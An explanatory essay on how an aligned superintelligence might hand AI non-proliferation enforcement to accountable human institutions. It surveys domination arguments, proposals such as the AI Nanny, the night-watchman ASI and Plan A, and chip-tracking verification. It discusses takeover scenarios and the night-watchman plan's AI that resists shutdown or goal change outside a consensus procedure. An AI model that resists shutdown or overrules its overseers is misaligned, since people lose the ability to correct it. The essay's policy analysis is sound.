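# Handing AI non-proliferation enforcement from a superintelligence to human institutions

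## Why a superintelligence that steps back leaves a problem behind

An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one. Most writing on the subject concerns alignment, the problem of making such a system reliably pursue what the people it answers to, or humanity as a whole, would want it to. A smaller literature is about what an aligned superintelligence, once built, should do about potential rivals. It could stop anyone else from building one, but people would then live under a power they cannot resist. If it steps back instead, a group with worse intentions or worse engineering may build a second superintelligence outside any agreed rules. One possible solution is a handover, in which the system develops the means of preventing rivals, such as inspection tools, limits on computing power or treaty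 mechanisms, passes them to accountable human institutions, and withdraws.

### Training, chips and weights

Present-day AI systems learn from examples rather than following rules written out by programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes the training process. Data passes through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a very long list of numbers, the model weights. They make up the trained system, and anyone who holds them can copy and run it.

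Training takes a lot of processing power, or compute. The most intensive stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. According to Inside Privacy's digest of the same report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or a twenty-fifth of that.

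The DeepSeek figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the race towards ASI. The draft treaty also explains why alignment is hard under this method. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal, and nobody can say with certainty how it would act in a situation unlike its training.

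### Why a rival matters when the first system is friendly

Even if the first superintelligence is aligned, the next may not be, because a second developer would train a separate set of weights for its own purposes and could make mistakes the first avoided. The risk therefore depends largely on how long the first developer's lead would last.

Recent experience suggests that leads in AI are short. A model's weights are a computer file that a thief can copy, and some developers publish theirs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that after such a release the risks spread across borders irreversibly, and that the safeguards are fairly easy to remove. Even if the weights stay secret, a developer can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases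 in which about 1,000 examples were enough to fine-tune a highly capable model. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private figure is probably the safer guide, and it is still under a year. The gap might be larger for superintelligence, since the first such system might pull much further ahead or its builders might guard their methods better. A halt that covers only some countries has a similar problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United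 States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last until the next developer caught up, likely in a couple of years.

The LessWrong essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how a single rival could take over. It predicts that the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems that match people across all kinds of tasks) will follow their owners' orders. It argues that those owners probably won't use them to stop everyone else, because that would mean sabotaging existing projects and then watching for new ones, at some risk of nuclear war. In this scenario, AGIs able to improve themselves spread to more and more owners, until one owner tells a system to hide, grow stronger and take over. The essay likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player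 gains by betraying the others although all would do better by cooperating. Here the players meet only once, their number keeps growing, and whoever strikes first probably wins.

One reader of the essay objected that if the first to strike wins, the first owner could also shut down every rival, so prevention cannot be as hard as the author says. Someone conceded this in reply but said that shutting down every rival could still be very difficult. Another reader doubted that attackers have such a large advantage in most fields, and named biotechnology as the closest case. A third expected superhuman advisers to warn every party against a fight that would ruin everyone. The author came to think that the world could survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, though not indefinitely. These objections weaken the claim that the most vicious owner must win, but a lot of risk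 remains, because a single field in which attack is easy may be enough, and each new owner adds another chance that somebody will try.

A rival system could also be dangerous without a hostile owner, because it may be misaligned. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible on present evidence, but recommends continued monitoring. That finding is a reason to be cautious about claims that disaster is near. It is less relevant to the handover, which would arise only after somebody had built a system far more capable than the ones that evidence covers.

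The obvious remedy is to leave the friendly system on guard. The physicist Max Tegmark imagined this in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the idea. Tegmark's "Gatekeeper" is a superintelligence whose one goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another. Even if it rarely intervened, it would need the power to find any data centre and overrule any government in order to stop any project anywhere.

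### Domination by a friendly power

Republican political philosophy has a name for what is wrong with living under such a guard. ("Republican" here refers to the tradition of the Roman republic, and to no modern party.) The name is domination, and its leading contemporary theorist is Philip Pettit of Princeton University. In his 1997 book *Republicanism* Pettit defined it in three parts. One party dominates another to the extent that it has

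1. the capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in choices that are otherwise the other's to make.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) explains each part. Interference covers removing an option, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. "Arbitrary" means that the power is unchecked, whether or not its use is wicked. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and managing one's own affairs. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak freely at election time. Pettit does not consider this freedom, because the worker speaks only with the employer's permission. A person can also be dominated without knowing it.

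Pettit's standard, which he calls the eyeball test, is that people should be secure enough to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This does not require perfect insulation from others. Social norms are sometimes enough to restrain powerful people, because they dislike being shunned, but it is hard to see how that would work on a superintelligence.

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied this theory to AI. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, took as his starting point a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that computers in control might, if people were lucky, keep them as pets. For Sparrow the trouble lies in having to be lucky. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply from a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, sets the argument out in numbered steps, which amount to this:

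1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them, and therefore should not want anything to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
3. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow spends most of his effort on the third step, since friendliness looks like a way around it. He answers that a system that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. The system might instead ask people what they want and then carry it out, like an executive serving a legislature. Sparrow grants that this objection has some merit, but thinks it meets only half of the requirement. On the republican view, power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Those who hold power must justify themselves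 in terms that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to check them when the justification fails. The final check on a government is its people's ability to overthrow it, and writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

Sparrow argues that people would remain subject to the system's will even if its designers could guarantee that it would never turn on them, as long as it could harm them if it ever wanted to. For people to be free, the system would have to be incapable of wanting to harm them. He doubts that designers could impose such a limit, and adds that permanently locking in a system's motives would also lock in any mistake in its idea of human interests. He therefore argues for halting research that might lead to superintelligence. That advice comes too late once the system exists, but the argument for it still applies.

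In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that a superintelligence would dominate people even under a narrow constitutional mandate. In the arrangement he examines, the system has authority over one domain, such as treaty compliance, and human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to fulfil its mandate, but argues that a formal override does little good if people lack the practical capacity to use it. Legislators can hold a central bank to account because they can judge its results and change its mandate. With a superintelligence, the gap in ability is itself the source of the domination, so the usual republican remedy of reforming the institution would not remove it. Rost also expects the mandate to grow. Legislatures would hand over more tasks because the system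 does them well, and crises would push it past its limits, with approval coming afterwards. He leaves open whether a new theory of non-domination could reach a more favourable conclusion, and concedes that standards drawn from democratic theory might seem bound to condemn such a ruler.

### Whether the loss of freedom is bad

Luck accepts nearly all of this but disputes what follows from it. He compares the imagined AI to God, in the minimal philosophical sense of a being with at least the AI's power, knowledge and goodness. Sparrow's reasons all apply to God too. God's interference would be well meant, but people could not control it, and they could neither overthrow God nor meet God as an equal. If Sparrow's argument is sound, people should also want there to be no God, whether or not they believe in one. Luck expects many readers to resist this conclusion. He looks for a difference between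 the two cases that would let them avoid it and finds none, so he questions the first premise and suggests that people should not want to be completely free.

Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, humanity grows decadent with the help of a friendly superintelligence and decides to attack alien civilisations to protect its luxuries. In the first, the system cannot act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the second, the system can act against human interests, and it prevents the attack. Luck judges the second future better, all things considered, even though only its system dominates people. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", with as much freedom as is possible alongside a power that would interfere only when that was right. He compares this with parents, who dominate their children and, on one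 republican account he cites, should do so as little as good care allows.

The argument has force for a guard against rivals, since stopping somebody from building a catastrophic weapon is about as good a reason to interfere as there could be. It does not show that the guard leaves people free, and Luck does not claim that it does. It also depends on the dominator being the right kind of agent, and Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one. People living under it would be badly placed to find out. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call the idea of being "rightly dominated" highly problematic if people understand how the system works, and even more so if they do not. Luck himself points out that the comparison with parents is limited because adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Parents' power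 is also supposed to end, so if the analogy supports a superintelligence on guard at all, it supports one that is preparing to give up the job.

### Three options

A superintelligence that does not want to rule can still keep enforcing non-proliferation. It then dominates, for the reasons Sparrow and Rost give, and its reluctance does not change the power it holds. Someone persuaded by Luck may accept this domination as a fair trade-off, but would be accepting it on trust.

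A superintelligence can leave for good, for example by deleting itself. This would end both its domination and the protection it provides. If the gaps between developers today are any guide, somebody else might then build a superintelligence within months or a few years, and nothing would ensure that it was friendly.

A superintelligence can also step back but keep the ability to return if a rival appears. People would run their own affairs in the meantime, and would-be violators would have reason to fear its return. But a system that can come back whenever it chooses resembles Pettit's employer, who says nothing at election time but could still fire the worker. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human power to override AI, quotes Pettit's distinction between "just happening to avoid" interference and being "more or less invulnerable to it". With a superintelligence in reserve, people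 may only happen to avoid interference, although much depends on who controls whether it returns.

The handover is meant to escape all three by keeping the protection in place without the superintelligence. Before it goes, the system leaves behind tools and rules that let people prevent a rival by themselves, and an enforcement body, made up of one or more human institutions, takes over the work. This body would hold real power over others, but its members would be people of ordinary ability whom courts, legislatures and voters can question, overrule and replace, which is the sort of check that republicans ask for. Human enforcement would not automatically come with such checks. Tegmark's list of futures also includes "1984", in which a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and holds back superintelligence permanently.

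The handover works only if human institutions can find and stop a rival in time without a superintelligence's help, and without turning into the state that Tegmark describes. The superintelligence must also actually give up its power, which it has not done if it keeps a hidden copy of itself or remains the only one able to understand and repair the tools it left. Doubts about the first condition make the second harder to meet, because the less people trust the institutions to cope alone, the stronger the case for keeping the superintelligence available, which the handover was meant to make unnecessary.

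## Proposed plans and who receives the power

For at least fifteen years, people have proposed that a powerful AI should guard the world for a while and then stop. Their plans differ in what the AI does, what ends its role and who takes over. A handover needs a human recipient, but most of the plans pass the power to another AI or to nobody in particular.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

An early and detailed plan came from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a "mildly superhuman" system to protect people from their own technology. In the meantime they would work out how to go through the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence grows so fast that nobody can foresee the result. Mild is a relative term here, since Goertzel put the system about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance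 and would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings. Its programmers would give it a fixed set of goals, in short:

- not to change those goals
- not to raise its own intelligence quickly
- to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods such as food and housing
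- to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
- not to do what a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance
- to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. The 200-year clause doesn't fit that comparison, because it passes control to a more intelligent AI instead of to humans. Goertzel called the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary and said he had no idea what would happen when the time was up, which was the whole point of buying time for research.

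Goertzel left people out of the succession because he doubted that they could do the job. His argument assumes that nobody can halt the advance of technology, that small groups will be able to do increasing damage, and that people will become less able to monitor what others are building. He described regulatory agencies as slow and unsophisticated. If he is right, a human agency that took over from the Nanny would fail for the same reasons the Nanny was needed. A supporter of the handover has to reject the premise about monitoring or argue that tools left behind by the Nanny would make it false.

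Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, shared the proposal on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter jimrandomh noticed that two of the goals conflict. The more intelligent successor would itself be a threatening technology, and preparing it "would require research and prototyping", so the Nanny would have to develop what it is supposed to suppress. Carl Shulman replied that the ban probably covered only unauthorised or unsupervised work. That reading removes the contradiction, but it gives the Nanny a monopoly on the most dangerous research and probably makes it the judge of when its own replacement is ready. The problem is smaller with a human successor, which doesn't have to be invented. But the Nanny would still have to teach people how to recognise a forbidden project, and that may be close to teaching them how to run one.

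The same commenter distrusted the clause about majority opposition, because whether people object to an action depends a lot on how it is presented. A clever system could split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, or people might come to trust it so much that they objected to nothing. Such trust would also make it harder to remove the Nanny. Richard Kennaway, another commenter, compared the Nanny to the British income tax, which Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. The tax still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time.

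In their 2012 paper *Intelligence Explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the more basic objection that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly AI. Goertzel disagreed. He thought that keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself is a thorny philosophical problem, whereas building a Nanny that mostly doesn't modify itself is "merely" a very large engineering project. Muehlhauser and Salamon seem to have the stronger argument, because a system has to understand a great deal about human values to predict what a strong majority would oppose. Their objection is weaker against the handover, which assumes that an aligned superintelligence already exists. But it raises the question of why anyone who could build a fully friendly AI would settle for a temporary guard. The best answer is probably the republican one, that people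 should not live under either.

### Ending the acute risk period

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now argues for a halt, used to hope that AI could play a much smaller part. Its strategy from around 2017 proposed using a limited AI to end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI. The limited AI would be aligned well enough to carry out a few specific tasks safely and would have no mandate to run anything. Its operators would use it to prevent others from building dangerous systems. Writers on AI safety call such a step a pivotal act, and a common example is using an AI to make microscopic robots that melt the world's advanced chips. In MIRI's plan, a stable period would follow, in which humanity could take its time to decide what it wants from the future.

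In this plan the AI's role ends when the task does. It comes closer than the other plans to giving power back to people, because humans deliberate and the AI is only a tool. But engineers can rebuild chip factories, so after the pivotal act a particular group, rather than humanity as a whole, would have to watch the factories or use the AI again. The obvious candidates are the AI's operators, who would be a company or government with the only such system in the world. MIRI left open how the job would pass from them to anybody more accountable.

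In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd expects AGI to spread until some owner attacks, which is a reason for urgency. A commenter granted that an early owner might be able to shut the others down, but doubted that the right people would do it. Decent owners hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst actor may well move first.

After the discussion, Herd came to expect that the early owners would act before AGI spread, even at some risk. He hoped the first governments with AGI would declare a global moratorium on developing it and share its benefits to win over other countries. They would enforce the ban with their own AGI, using as little force as possible. That AGI would then help work out how to give an AI good values of its own. Finally, the governments would launch a "sovereign ASI", which acts on those values instead of taking orders, and hand their power over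 to it.

A reader who preferred an international treaty saw a problem with any plan in which an AI enforces non-proliferation. If most people did not believe in the danger, an AI that sabotaged risky projects would turn almost everyone against it, and might then have to fight the people it was protecting. A human institution could meet the same resistance, but it can at least ask for consent before it acts, and its members can lose office if they don't get it.

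### The night-watchman ASI

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a post by an alignment researcher visiting the research group Forethought, proposes that the major powers jointly set up a superintelligence modeled on the night-watchman state. Such a state, an idea the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized, protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does little else. The ASI would do the same job between countries, stopping invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leaving ordinary crime to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the ASI would destroy the weapons without hurting anyone.

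Under the proposal, the watchman would also have some duties that go well beyond this. It would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, prevent AI-backed dictatorships from making themselves permanent, and block extortion in negotiations. It would be central to a treaty between powers such as the United States and China, at a point when both are racing towards ASI and researchers have more or less solved alignment. The governments would first agree on a written list of its duties, then make its training open enough for each to check that the others had not planted a hidden loyalty in it.

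According to the proposal, the biggest threat to the watchman is another superintelligence. The watchman would either prevent training runs that might produce one or audit the new system to make sure it would not do anything the watchman would want to stop. Countries would still want better AI, so the watchman would keep improving itself and raise the permitted level of AI while keeping it below its own. Goertzel's Nanny, by contrast, would keep its intelligence nearly constant. The rising level makes the plan easier for governments to accept, but it also makes the watchman harder to replace. A human institution that took over after twenty years would have to supervise AI systems far stronger than those that existed when the watchman began.

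The proposal includes a retirement clause that would let the major powers change the watchman's duties or retire it, but only by consensus. The author thinks this should be difficult, and that the clause should not name the United States or China, since neither may be important in a hundred years. The watchman would resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims outside this procedure. Because retirement requires consensus, a single major power that was doing well under the watchman could keep it in place against the wishes of all the others, and smaller countries would have no vote. One commenter added that the terms of any exit would depend on what each power could fall back on if the talks failed.

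Retirement is not a handover either, because nobody inherits the watchman's work. The author suggests who might settle unclear cases while the watchman is operating: a panel of humans, of AIs or of humans with AI help, or the watchman itself, by simulating such a panel. The author does not suggest who would block and audit rivals after it is gone. Countries might form a world government, much as the American states formed a union, and the watchman would allow this as long as nobody used coercion. The author had meant to draft something like a constitution for that government, but decided to leave the question to people with far smarter AI advisers. That may be sensible for a world government, which can wait, but the powers could not safely retire the watchman until they had settled who would stop rivals.

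Several readers doubted that the watchman would stay within its limits. One thought a global monopoly on violence was alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and preferred a future that emphasised freedom and faster work on defensive technologies. Another expected governments to reject the plan as a whole, because hardly any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort, even if it wanted protection from rogue superintelligence. This second objection is fairly encouraging for the handover, because the new body would only enforce AI non-proliferation, which governments might accept.

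A less encouraging commenter asked what the ASI would add. The commenter argued that states can already make very strong commitments, for instance by promising a nuclear response to anyone who breaks a rule, but don't because they don't know what they want to commit to. States have also seldom deferred to impartial judges, although they could have found some. If that is right, even excellent verification tools would not make a handover work, because states lack the will to be bound. The commenter did think that an impartial AI enforcer that would not exploit its power might be a big improvement, and a handover to humans would give that up.

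### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has published a plan with the opposite order, in which human enforcement comes first and AI control follows. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it on 9 July 2026 as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

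Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The scenario's planners expect to find 98.5% of these existing chips. The governments move the chips into licensed data centres where each side can inspect the other's work. From the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, and in the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while people and AIs from other companies and countries watch them.

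Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. The system has no global regulator. He compared it to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, as the wartime allies were, although they did not fully trust each other and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. The comparison suggests that human enforcement would take a lot of routine work, even with good instruments. The alliance also shows that distrustful powers can cooperate closely for a few years against a common enemy, though it broke up soon after the enemy was gone.

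Around 2040 in the scenario, people hand the AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, once they are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy, but the AIs have the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so a leader who tried to launch them for no reason would fail. The AIs begin building superintelligence soon afterwards, though Alexander would let them wait until 2100 if they needed to. He gives the power to AIs because he thinks the remaining dangers, such as a collapsed deal or a nuclear war, come from "misaligned humans doing bad things". He says the AIs would "continue to let humans run the policy layer". Pettit would object to the word "let", because people would be governing themselves only with the AIs' permission.

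*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft that the AI Futures Project posted for comment, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they put AIs in a position to take over if the AIs chose to. People hand off decisions when AIs make the choices in practice, even if a human formally approves them, as when a child king approves whatever his grand vizier suggests. Plan A ends with a complete handoff of trust and a partial handoff of decisions. A reason the draft gives for taking such a risk is that the United States and China might want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty forever, and could rely on suitably trained AIs to keep the promise when they could not rely on each other.

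The handover would have to reverse both steps. Taking back trust means the superintelligence can no longer overrule people. Taking back decisions is harder to confirm, because an enforcement body that always followed a retired superintelligence's advice would be in the same position as the child king. One reader of the draft found the idea of handing off trust hard to pin down, because a company's employees could ruin it by acting together, yet nobody says the shareholders have surrendered control. This reader preferred to ask how much oversight exists and how many separate parties hold power. Those questions are also a good way to judge a human enforcement body.

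Most of the argument about Plan A's ending concerns its speed. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of the plan, would prefer a slower handoff. Mowshowitz agrees and says the plan's authors do too. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers a full halt, because he expects people who use AI to help with alignment work to converge on wrong answers and push ahead anyway. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, and he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

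### How long Plan A relies on people

Plan A has human institutions enforce non-proliferation for about a decade, partly because its supporters expect them to fail if they do it for much longer. Alexander mainly worries that the deal would collapse. He points to the START treaties on nuclear arms, which held for a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, and to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely survived two years. He also fears that a hidden project would eventually catch up, and that cheaper training would let too many people build dangerous AI for anyone to monitor them all. Kokotajlo says that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but allowing it to continue would not make the deal more durable.

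These worries apply even more strongly to the handover, because its enforcement body would have no set date for an AI to take over from it. A superintelligence might leave behind better instruments than Plan A's inspectors would have, and perhaps better treaty terms, but it could not make future governments want to keep the treaty.

The plan also gives little detail on how the governments would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, cites a 2031 episode in the scenario. A Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use, which Chinese regulators accept and American regulators want to ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In the scenario, countries generally ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's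 opinion weighted by its bargaining power. The critic replies that states make agreements to avoid this kind of contest, as they did with the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures. Each government could also cripple the other's economy by destroying its data centres, so both would want to know before signing how disputes would be handled short of that. The critic suspects that the omission is deliberate, because a voting rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

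A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and had chosen to keep it loose. He or she said that research everyone can see, plus a credible threat, would still be better than the present situation, and that the team would gladly adopt a better design. This is a fair defence of Plan A as an improvement on a race, but it would be a weak defence of a permanent enforcement body, which would face many such disputes and could not count on two leaders settling each one by phone.

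AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of research topics from the day after the release, asks for better proposals for the American regulator. The regulator should reason well, resist capture by industry, have good internal incentives and be one that existing powers would want to empower. The group has its own proposal but says it is especially uncertain about the plan's approach to domestic governance. It also wants a more serious study of how often international agreements decay.

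### Whether any plan names a human recipient

None of these plans has an AI hand the task of stopping rivals to a specific human institution. MIRI's plan leaves the future to humanity in general, and the night-watchman's retirement clause specifies who may dismiss the AI but not who replaces it. Plan A names states, regulators and inspectors and describes their work in some detail, but they do that work before the AI takes over. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also relies on human enforcement, but it aims to prevent superintelligence, so there would be none to hand over the task.

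This is a small sample. The AI Futures Project says that nobody has worked out other options, such as an indefinite halt or a single international project, in nearly as much depth as Plan A, so somebody may have sketched a plan with a human recipient without developing it. Still, the omission seems to have reasons behind it. Goertzel doubted that people could keep watch, and Alexander doubts that they will keep their agreements, so both end with an AI in charge. To answer them convincingly, a handover plan would have to list what its enforcement body can do. Plan A's human stage provides part of that list, which is to find nearly all the chips, inspect what they are doing, and stop a forbidden project. The list still needs a way to settle disputes between powers that can each leave the agreement.

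| Plan | What the AI does | What ends its role | Who takes over | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny (Goertzel) | Monitors the world and suppresses threatening technology | A 200-year limit | A more intelligent AI | Who judges that the successor is ready |
| Limited AI (MIRI, around 2017) | Carries out a task that stops other developers | Completion of the task | Humanity in general | Which institution keeps watch afterwards |
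| AGI-enforced moratorium (Herd) | Enforces a ban for the first governments with AGI | Launch of a "sovereign ASI" | That ASI | How governments agree to the ban |
| Night-watchman ASI | Keeps peace between countries; blocks or audits rivals | Consensus of the major powers | Nobody named; possibly a world government | Who stops rivals after retirement |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Works on alignment under human control, then takes the final say over the gravest decisions | No fixed end | Trusted AIs, around 2040; people keep everyday policy | How governments settle disputes before then |

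## Tools for counting chips and checking what they are used for

Most proposals for preventing a rival superintelligence start by monitoring chips rather than researchers, published methods or finished models. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, sell and plug in, so they are easier to track than methods, which people can memorize, or models, which are files. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have a lot of it.

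*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, divides the work into two parts. Inspectors have to check that the declared uses of chips follow the rules, and make sure that there are no undeclared uses, in known data centres or hidden ones. To do this, they would register the chips, confirm that the chips stay where their owners say they are, and find out what the chips are being used for. A departing superintelligence could leave behind tools for all of this, though people can already do much of it themselves.

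### How small a cluster matters

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors specific limits to enforce. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The limit is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the treaty, because many of their weights are already public. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. The treaty also requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit.

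The two kinds of limit are connected because the time a run takes is its size in FLOP divided by the combined useful speed of its chips. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes one chip about 79 years, 16 chips about 5 years, and 1,000 chips about 29 days. Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume that the violator's chips run at half their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise.

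| H100-type chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 4 × 10^14 per second | Time at the rate Scher and colleagues assume | When they expect such clusters to be registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 years | 32 years | Never |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |

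The smallest cluster inspectors must track depends on how long a hidden one could run before they found it. If they were sure to find it within a year, they would need to track clusters of about 80 chips at the slower speed, or about 32 at the faster one. The 16-chip limit is well below both figures, which leaves some margin for better chips or slower inspectors. But it leaves no margin for the 10^23 limit on older models. At the faster speed, 16 chips would reach that limit in about ten weeks, and their owner would not have to declare them.

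Clusters of around 1,000 chips are probably the most worrying, because they can finish a forbidden run within a month and may be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could locate data centres of about 10,000 chips, say it is unclear whether they could find those with 1,000, and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100.

With the methods of 2025, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would not by itself produce a superintelligence. The largest runs that year were about a hundred times bigger. A secret run of that larger size would take 1,000 chips nearly eight years, or 100,000 chips a month, and a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide. The treaty's threshold is low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

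### Registering the chips

The first register would combine owners' declarations with manufacturers' reports of what they made and sold. Manufacturers' reports are unusually good for AI chips because so few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China's domestic supply chain produces some notable AI chips, so inspectors would have to cover that too.

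Under the draft treaty, each country has 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register with the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction, so that nobody can write off a chip and then repair it. For new chips, monitoring starts at the fabrication plant and continues until installation in a declared facility.

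Auditors can then subtract the number of chips declared or destroyed from the number made to find how many are missing. To locate the missing chips, the authorities could use satellite images, electricity data, interviews, whistleblowers and sting operations against smugglers. An H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a large data centre needs power lines that are visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

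Chips bought before anyone kept track are harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They also point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Even if inspectors found the 98.5% of existing chips that Plan A's planners expect, 15,000 would be missing for every million in the world. Someone who split these into 15 clusters of 1,000 could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP on each within a month.

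The draft treaty also sets too optimistic a deadline for finding small clusters. It gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, but under the schedule in its appendix, finding clusters near 16 chips would take until the second year. At the speed its drafters assume, 16 chips would finish a forbidden run in about the same time.

A government that wants to hide its own chips is a more serious problem than a smuggler, because it controls the police and the sales records. Foreign inspectors could still check factory output, satellite images and electricity use, but they could not run sting operations in that country and could not rely as much on interviews. They would depend heavily on whistleblowers and spies.

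None of this requires new technology, and registration is probably the part that people could start soonest. It should also get easier over time. AI chips usually last only a few years, so if inspectors watched every factory, the untracked stock would gradually wear out. After a decade, an enforcement body would worry mainly about secret factories, which are much harder to build than secret data centres.

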